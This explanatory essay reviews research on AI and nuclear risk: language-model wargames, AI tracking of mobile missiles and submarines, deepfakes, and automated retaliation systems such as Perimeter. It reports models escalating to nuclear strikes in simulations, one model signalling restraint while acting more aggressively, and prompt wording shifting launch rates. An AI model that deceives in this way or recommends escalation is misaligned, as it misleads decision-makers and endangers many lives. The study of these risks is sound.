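Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and several tactical strikes, respectively, but the accident rule turned both choices into all-out war.

It also matters that Payne counted games rather than decisions. An average game involved about 31 choices, and a single one at 450 or above put the game in the 95%. Payne reports 28 such choices with a later turn to follow. The final turns could add at most 42, so these choices made up between 4% and 11% of the roughly 658 in the tournament. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, the share of games with at least one would be:

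1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%

If choices were independent, even a 2% chance of a nuclear strike at each one would affect 47% of games. Real choices in a game aren't independent, but the calculation shows why results look so much worse when counted by game than by answer. The count by game is arguably the better measure of danger, since a single nuclear strike could start a nuclear war.

### Deception, concessions and deadlines

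Payne measured deception by comparing each model's signals with its actions. He counted them as matching if their hidden values were within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

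The scale may explain part of that pattern. At the bottom of the ladder, 50 points covers several steps, so a model that announced sanctions (20) and then ordered artillery and air strikes (60) would count as honest. Higher up, a model that announced a nuclear test (250) and then made a nuclear threat (350) would count as deceptive, though the two are only one step apart. The scale doesn't explain why, when Claude's actions at middle levels didn't match its signals, the actions were nearly always more aggressive.

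No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the nuclear threats and strikes that Payne could follow up.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached 450 in one of its six places in open-ended games and in all eight of its places in games with a deadline. Payne suspects that its safety training, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, created a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban. That would matter to anyone testing a model's safety, but the experiment can't establish it, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the feared first strike and the threat to the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

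### Earlier experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which one language model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The model chose each nation's moves from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

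Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. Most of the other increases were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers were more worried by sudden jumps they could not predict.

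Nuclear strikes were rare among the models that had received safety training. They made up about 0.1–0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Its stated reasons for one attack included "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell that version as a military adviser, but the difference shows how much safety training matters. Rivera and colleagues warn that users can sometimes undo this training.

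Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, added human players for comparison. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, for a game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. The players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

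The results of this study were mixed, although Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the human experts. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. Models chose more aggressively when asked to simulate a discussion first, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts.

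The simulated discussions were poor. The advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. Someone who asked one of these models to play a cautious adviser and then a hawkish one might have received much the same advice twice.

### Newer models and different instructions

In 2025, Xu and colleagues found results similar to Rivera's in 12 more recent models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

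The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on military AI for the US government. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy. About half of the 151 scenarios were crises in which the model advised a real nuclear-armed state whether to avoid escalation, make a conventional threat or attack, or make a nuclear threat or attack.

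Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

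The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the countries' actual nuclear policies rather than bias. For example, a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

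Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can change its decision. Nine models advised a fictional country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would always win without retaliation, but in one version the country was already certain to win without one. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of runs when prompted in English, but in none when prompted in Japanese.

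Touchent then kept the English prompt and added an instruction to write all the analysis in a particular language. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when that language was English and was 37% when it was Japanese. Neither instruction gave the model any new information about the crisis. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

### Do the results come from the model or the game?

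Three of these experiments used GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single decisions in 76 crisis scenarios | Recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Games of up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 places |
| Payne, with a deadline | Games of 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 places |
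| Touchent | One final move; a launch wins without retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but they differ so much that no single number can describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

Payne's game encouraged escalation in several ways. The side that escalated more gained territory, and the models could see the results after each turn. The instructions for the first-strike scenario stated that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A leader who used tactical weapons could also win without then having to govern a country full of casualties. It isn't surprising that the models escalated under these rules and never made concessions.

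The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear signal. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players and answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know".

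Fictional stakes are another problem, because a model may treat an attack in a game as less serious than a real one. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not telling the models they were in a simulation, and still saw occasional nuclear strikes. The refusals Touchent encountered offer limited protection, since a planner could describe a real crisis as an exercise, deliberately or out of habit.

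*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on a real war, the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each point. They often reasoned well about military posture and deterrence, but were less reliable in politically ambiguous situations involving many parties, which is the kind of situation they would have to judge in a nuclear crisis. However, the models assessed events rather than choosing what a country should do, so the study doesn't show whether real stakes make them more cautious.

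The biggest gap in this research is the lack of human comparisons. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders were not playing under his game's rules. Human experts might also use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded it. In Lamparth's game, 65% of the human teams that began with de-escalation chose aggressive actions in the second round, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers and recommend collecting them. Having people play Payne's game with the same instructions would show how much of the escalation is specific to AI.

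### What if the model only advises?

AI Frontiers objects that such experiments give a machine a role no government would give it, because leaders would neither let a program make a nuclear decision nor blindly follow its advice. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. If so, his tournament is not a forecast of how a nuclear war might begin.

But a model could influence a decision much earlier, when staff use it to summarise a crisis or draft the options. A president who rejected every suggestion from a model could still be choosing from a list that a model had helped to write. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues thought models were more likely to advise people than to act on their own. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and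 overwhelm them with information.

For this purpose, the inconsistency matters more than the 95%. A staff officer who asks a model once sees one answer and can't tell that the next might have been different. Repeating the question, reordering the options and rewording the prompt would reveal some of the instability. But consistency isn't proof of good judgement. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

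The list of options can also distort the advice. When Jensen and colleagues allowed models to answer "None of the above" in a small sample of crisis questions, the models did so 19% of the time. In those cases they usually combined several listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. An officer who asks a model to pick from a fixed list may never see these alternatives.

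Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could make them seem more normal. This could happen even if nobody follows the advice. Automation bias might add to the effect, but none of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes what people decide. Researchers could test that by giving two groups of officers the same crisis, providing only one group with options drafted by a model, and comparing how often each group recommends a nuclear threat.

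## How can AI outside the nuclear command system cause escalation?

AI could push a country towards nuclear war even if no nuclear command system used it. A rival's software might find missiles the country thought it had hidden. Conventional forces that use AI to pick targets might hit something the country's nuclear forces depend on. Or somebody might use AI to deceive the country's leaders. Finding hidden weapons would do the most damage to deterrence, but it is very hard. Conventional attacks have already reached nuclear-capable forces, and fabricated news has fooled a minister in a nuclear-armed state.

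### How would AI find a hidden missile?

Deterrence depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Silos can't move, so Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries, known as mobile launchers, which drive between hiding places. An attacker planning a counterforce strike, which targets nuclear weapons and their command system, would have to find all the launchers at roughly the same time.

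Several kinds of sensor could contribute. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and can either take detailed pictures or pick out moving vehicles. Other satellites can locate radio transmitters. Soldiers' phones may help too. Shaw and colleagues mention a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023. The Russian government said the soldiers' phones had given away their position.

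AI would combine satellite images, radar tracks and radio signals to track missile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process. Developers could train software on pictures of launchers, many of which China has paraded through Beijing. The software would scan new images for similar vehicles and match them with the radar and radio data, so that one satellite could pick up a launcher that another had lost. The US military has funded secret research on using AI to track launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, according to DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*.

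Delay after a sighting matters because the launcher keeps moving. An hour after the last sighting, a launcher driving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 60 km, a search area of about 11,300 square km. After five minutes, it could be anywhere within 5 km, a search area of about 79 square km, which is 144 times smaller.

But the launcher can also keep driving while the attacker's missile is in the air. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) gives a flight time of 14 minutes for an American submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 km away. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour.

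| Time from last sighting to firing | Area when the attacker fires | Area after a 14-minute flight | Area after a 30-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11,300 sq km | 17,200 sq km | 25,400 sq km |
| 5 minutes | 79 sq km | 1,130 sq km | 3,850 sq km |
| None (live tracking) | 0 | 620 sq km | 2,830 sq km |

Once flight time is included, the faster detection makes the area only about 15 times smaller for the submarine missile and 7 times smaller for the intercontinental one. All these areas are upper limits because roads and terrain restrict where a heavy lorry can go.

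The attacker could cover the remaining area with nuclear explosions. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it could choose between roads or drive off them. At three dozen each, 20 launchers would take 720 warheads. Li concluded that the United States could destroy a Chinese force of that size if it knew where every launcher was at the start. The launchers were protected mainly because their locations were unknown, and AI could reveal them.

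Updating a missile's directions in flight would require far fewer warheads. But the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new directions, because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

### What can the other side do about it?

Watching a whole country with radar satellites is expensive. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, simulated different groups of these satellites and found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for the military ones that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. But according to Fetter and Sankaran, each can survey only about a hundredth of the area. Matching the coverage of one military satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, costing $0.5–1 billion,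 so the area covered per dollar has at most roughly doubled.

A government can often hide mobile missiles cheaply, for instance by hanging netting over roads or building decoy launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile lorry that looked exactly like an ordinary goods lorry, of which it had hundreds of thousands. AI can also help with hiding by generating fake radio traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters. A country might save its best tricks for a war, so that the attacker's software would have to work perfectly against methods it had never been tested on. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less safe.

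Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that might expose them and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, helps. Sanchez expects gradual improvement and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

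*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years. More sensitive software detects more submarines but also raises more false alarms, and an enemy can add noise and decoys. New sensors are also easier to install near home, where they protect a country's own submarines, than in a distant ocean.

Chinese articles have claimed that a new detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, quoted by Asia Times, replied that nobody has shown the necessary sensor network exists. Horowitz (2026), testifying to a US commission on China, cautioned that little public information is available about Transparent Oceans, a Chinese undersea initiative.

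The history of submarine tracking is some reason to be cautious about these reassurances. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well during parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters. Such a temporary advantage could return. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. The countermeasures described above take time to build, so if one side progressed very fast, the other might not keep up.

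### Why fear might matter more than success

An attacker would need to be almost certain of finding every weapon. If it had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it would destroy all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Even at 99% each, at least one would survive in nearly one case in five. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

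The defender's position is different, because it can't see how well its rival's software works and may assume the worst. A government that thinks it could lose most of its weapons in a surprise attack has several options, and most of them make a crisis more dangerous:

- **Build more.** At three dozen warheads per launcher, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600, nearly the whole American arsenal of about 3,700. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) expects arms races for this reason.
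- **Disperse early.** Launchers are safer away from their bases, but the rival may see them preparing to leave and be tempted to strike first. Fetter and Sankaran think this could happen even if nobody could track the launchers afterwards.
- **Launch on warning.** The weapons would no longer need to survive an attack.
- **Strike first.** This makes sense only to a leader who already thinks war is unavoidable.

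CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* asks whether rivals would move towards policies of using nuclear weapons first if their submarines became easier to find.

This reasoning is plausible but hard to test, since a build-up like China's may have other causes. The same technology can also reassure governments. Large groups of small satellites could make warning and communications systems much harder to destroy, and better surveillance could help states check that a rival is keeping to an arms control agreement.

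### When a conventional attack looks like a nuclear one

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, satellites or networks. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton argued that entanglement could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side wanted.

American early-warning satellites also help missile defences shoot down conventional missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war might disable one simply to get its own missiles through. The United States could reasonably suspect that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton called this misinterpreted warning. The United States might also worry that further losses would leave it unable to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and feel that it had to act while it still could. Finally, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate at all. In each case the escalation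 is inadvertent, because the attacker acts deliberately but does not intend the nuclear effect.

AI could make this problem worse by helping conventional forces find and strike more targets. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces in the 2026 war with Iran used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts, including their own forces and possible targets, and to assign thousands of strikes. The commentary doesn't specify how much AI contributed to choosing the more than 10,000 targets that US forces hit in the first four weeks.

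Against a nuclear-armed opponent, even a small error rate would matter. If one target in a thousand had an undetected nuclear role, a campaign striking 10,000 targets a month would hit ten of them in that time. Software trained to find missile launchers might identify a vehicle correctly without distinguishing what kind of warhead it carried. Planners can reduce the risk by listing sites to avoid, but the list would omit anything the opponent had hidden.

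Naval war poses a similar problem. China keeps its missile submarines in waters close to home, where its attack submarines also operate. An American crew hunting the attack submarines could end up threatening the missile submarines too. Stefanick quotes a recommendation that the United States consider limiting such hunts, even if doing so somewhat reduced its conventional advantage. Better sonar software would make the hunts more effective. It would also make that choice more urgent, unless it could reliably tell the two kinds of submarine apart.

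### Ukraine and India

In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from civilian lorries parked near five Russian airbases. Shaw and colleagues report that the drones struck nuclear-capable bombers. Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had a good military reason to attack them. But Russia also relies on them for nuclear deterrence.

The Arms Control Association cites a potentially more serious case. It warns that AI-enabled autonomous weapons could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India "launched such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan. It names no site and gives no evidence, and "such an attack" could mean one that used AI or just one on nuclear-related infrastructure.

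India did strike several Pakistani airbases that May, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Airbases are ordinary targets in a conventional war, so this doesn't show that India was aiming at the nuclear command system. The Indian air force publicly denied rumours that it had also struck Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site. The case is good evidence that conventional attacks can come close to nuclear command, but not that AI caused one to do so.

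Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that any attack on nuclear-related forces will quickly lead to nuclear war. But two cases can't show that the risk is small. If each attack had carried a 20% chance of a nuclear response, the chance of no nuclear response to either would still have been 64%.

### Breaking into networks and faking the news

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect a rival's nuclear command, though also the most uncertain. An intruder might disrupt warnings or delay orders long enough for other forces to attack. But nuclear networks are probably among a state's best protected, and AI can help defend them. The intruder would need to remain undetected, perhaps for months. Testing software on the real network would risk discovery, so the intruder would have to rely on a model of it built from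 incomplete information.

An intrusion could be dangerous even if it failed, because a defender that discovers one may not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack. The intruder's intent is harder to judge when nuclear and conventional systems are entangled. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that if the Pentagon combines its nuclear and conventional command systems as planned, a cyberattack on conventional operations could look like a threat to the nuclear arsenal.

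Deceiving a leader may be easier than breaking into a command network. The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried about fake audio or video of people a president trusts. An enemy might use such fakes to provoke a mistaken retaliation, or to make the president doubt a genuine warning or the loyalty of the forces. The enemy could also target the people who operate the weapons, using personal data to tailor messages to many of them and sending these to private phones that their employers don't monitor.

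False reports have already fooled senior officials without AI. In 2016 a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have since reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. But a public statement is much less serious than an order to launch, which would normally follow a warning from satellites or radar.

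### Could a third party start the war?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) uses the 2016 hoax to revive a Cold War worry about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small nuclear power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting. Johnson argues that the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could launch AI-enhanced cyberattacks on warning satellites and radars, or spread large amounts of false information during a crisis, when leaders are making hurried, intuitive judgements.

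Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours have mobilised their armies after a terrorist attack. A third party releases a fake recording of a general in the first country ordering a missile strike, and at the same time disables some of the second country's warning screens. The second government doubts the recording but sends its mobile launchers out of their bases as a precaution. The first government's satellites detect the launchers moving. Both sides are now reacting to real evidence, so exposing the fake recording may not be enough to calm them.

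For this to end in nuclear war, the third party would have to get into a well-protected network at the right moment, and the two governments would have to fail to clear up the confusion by talking to each other. Johnson accepts that attacking a warning system is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. Producing the recording is already much easier than disabling the screens. Israel defused a hoax in 2016 by denying it. Convincing fakes would make that harder, because a frightened government might suspect that the denial was fake too.

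## Could automatic retaliation make deterrence stronger?

Automatic retaliation could strengthen deterrence for a country whose leaders might die in a surprise attack before they could respond. It would add little for a country that keeps missile submarines hidden at sea. It could also turn a computer error into a nuclear war. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system. In a recent experiment, British members of parliament were somewhat less willing to defy a Russian nuclear threat when a computer controlled the launch.

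### Threats that nobody can take back

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, will probably win, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. Automating a nuclear launch could work in the same way, because a leader may shrink from ordering a suicidal launch, but a computer will carry it out unless its programmers have told it not to.

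If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. The trick also fails if the other driver doesn't notice it or suspects there is a spare steering wheel.

Another argument for automation is that it could ensure retaliation after a nuclear attack. An attacker might hope to prevent a response by killing the leaders and cutting their links to the forces, which strategists call decapitation. If retaliation would follow anyway, the attacker gains much less by striking first. The defender's leaders may also be calmer, since they have less reason to launch on warning if they know that retaliation doesn't depend on their survival.

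### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system, Perimeter, dates from the 1980s, and Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked once someone had turned it on:

1. Sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
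3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, describe signal rockets that would then have sent launch orders to the missiles by radio if other links had failed. The United States had similar rockets, but they report that it never built them into a dead-hand system because it feared accidents.

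Perimeter could be triggered only after its sensors registered nuclear explosions, so the sunlight that set off a false alarm in Soviet satellites in 1983 could not have triggered it. A mistaken launch would have required a false reading of an explosion, a broken communications link and an official who took both as signs of an attack.

But that official might have been a weak safeguard. Alone in a bunker, he would have had little evidence besides the machine's output. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes an experiment with pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they wrongly told the researchers there had been other evidence.

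Accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Reiner and Wehsener insist that people were fully involved. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describe a loss of contact as leading to a launch, without mentioning any official's involvement. They suggest that Perimeter let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike and still retaliate, which would have given those leaders a reason to be patient.

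Its present state is even less certain. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it still works and has been improved, while Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may be active in some form. Neither account establishes whether Russia has changed the triggers or the official's role.

### An American dead hand?

Two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider an automated system of its own. They argued that new Russian weapons could leave a president with at most six minutes to decide. They considered three other remedies: forces sturdy enough to absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. The fourth option was an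 AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this would go further than Perimeter, because the system would assess the attack itself.

Their 2024 article describes how it might work. In peacetime, after an election, the president and advisers would go through possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

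The best part of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is having presidents rehearse, though that doesn't require AI. They point out that presidents don't take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so a president might go through the process for the first time during a real attack.

Automatic mode is far more dangerous than Perimeter because it would respond to incoming weapons instead of explosions. It would in effect be launch on warning without a president's decision. As with Higgins's proposal for several algorithms, the agreement rule would fail if all the algorithms made the same mistake, and the system would then not call in a person.

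The Pentagon rejected the idea. Shanahan, who then ran its AI centre, told a conference that his immediate answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). In 2025 he still held that only human leaders should make launch decisions.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gave the most detailed reply, arguing that the new Russian weapons had not changed much. The Poseidon torpedo, for instance, can't reach a command centre in Nebraska, and submarine-launched cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien also claimed that hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary long-range missiles. Tracy and Wright's simulations don't quite support that claim, but they don't support a collapse in warning time either.

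O'Brien's stronger objection is that an automatic system's data may be unreliable. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the AI that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see every piece. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy may have fed the sensors false information for months and then begun destroying them. O'Brien wants AI to help analysts sort intelligence, and he recommends simpler protections against decapitation, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and British-style letters of last resort for submarine captains. These would provide much of the benefit claimed for an automatic system while leaving the decision to a person.

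Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered that critics expect perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress. He also expected the technology's limits to shrink. AI has improved enormously since 2019, but data on real nuclear attacks is still lacking.

### Do automated threats work?

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn of a more aggressive use of automation, in which a country such as Russia could invade a neighbour and use an automated nuclear threat to keep others from intervening. Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain.

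Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia, a member of NATO. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, people control the launch, while in the other, a Russian AI system will launch automatically if it detects NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

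Members of the public saw only one version, but each MP saw both, in random order. In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told participants that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. They dropped that sentence from the other two experiments because a real system might include an override.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
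|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the red line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

The MPs' results are the most relevant to policy and also the strangest. Automation made them more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters. The effect is also small, since nine points is about ten of the 117 MPs.

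Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how MPs reacted to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34% after the vague warning and about 39% after an explicit threat under human control. Automating the threat barely changed that estimate. Making the threat explicit also did about twice as much as automating it to make MPs back down.

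The scenario removed the main obstacle to such a threat by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real government would have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that no state would share the system's code, and that states have a reason to bluff about automation if it brings leverage. They argue that a reasonable chance that the system exists might be enough to frighten an opponent. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because every participant who read about the system also read that it was real.

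The experiments also don't show whether automatic retaliation would deter a nuclear attack. They tested a threat meant to protect conquered territory, and many people would take such a threat for a bluff. A threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack is already much more believable, so automating it would add less credibility.

Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation to anyone. They warn of malfunctions, hacking and excessive trust in computers, and want NATO countries to avoid such systems even if rivals build them. They think the surest protection against an automated threat is a nuclear force that can survive a first strike.

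### How much accident risk would be worth it?

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of nuclear attack each year, and automatic retaliation would cut this to 0.5%. If an accidental launch would do as much harm as an attack, automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident. Adding 0.3 points would lower the combined risk from 1% to 0.8%, while adding 0.7 points would raise it to 1.2%.

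A country that is less likely to be attacked can accept less risk of an accident from automatic retaliation. If the chance of attack were only 0.1% a year and automation halved it, the system could add at most 0.05 percentage points of accident risk a year, or one accident in 2,000 years, without raising the overall risk.

Nobody could show from experience that a system met these limits. To be 95% confident that the yearly accident risk was below 0.5%, engineers would need about 600 years of operation without an accident (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the safer country, they would need about 6,000. Simulated years could replace real ones, but only if the simulations resembled real crises. Leaders could reduce the risk by keeping the system off in peacetime, as the Soviet Union apparently intended with Perimeter. But they would then turn it on in a crisis, when damaged sensors and broken communication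 links are most likely.

The benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody knows the yearly chance of attack or how much automation would reduce it. A government that already wanted the system could easily choose estimates that justified it.

### Would any leader hand over the decision?

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that the question has no practical importance because leaders wouldn't let an AI decide on nuclear war. Elected leaders wouldn't even let one choose a Supreme Court justice, and a leader who proposed it could expect to lose office. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders, the commentary adds, are even less willing to share power.

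This argument is persuasive when a leader is alive, in control and has time to think, but Perimeter was meant for use after the leader was dead. Soviet leaders arranged for someone else to decide once they had no power left to protect. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave others authority to launch in some circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. These leaders delegated to people, so their choices aren't proof that anyone would delegate to a machine. But a dictator who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine. A president using Lowther and McGiffin's system might not feel that he had given up the decision, because the software would carry out choices he had already made.

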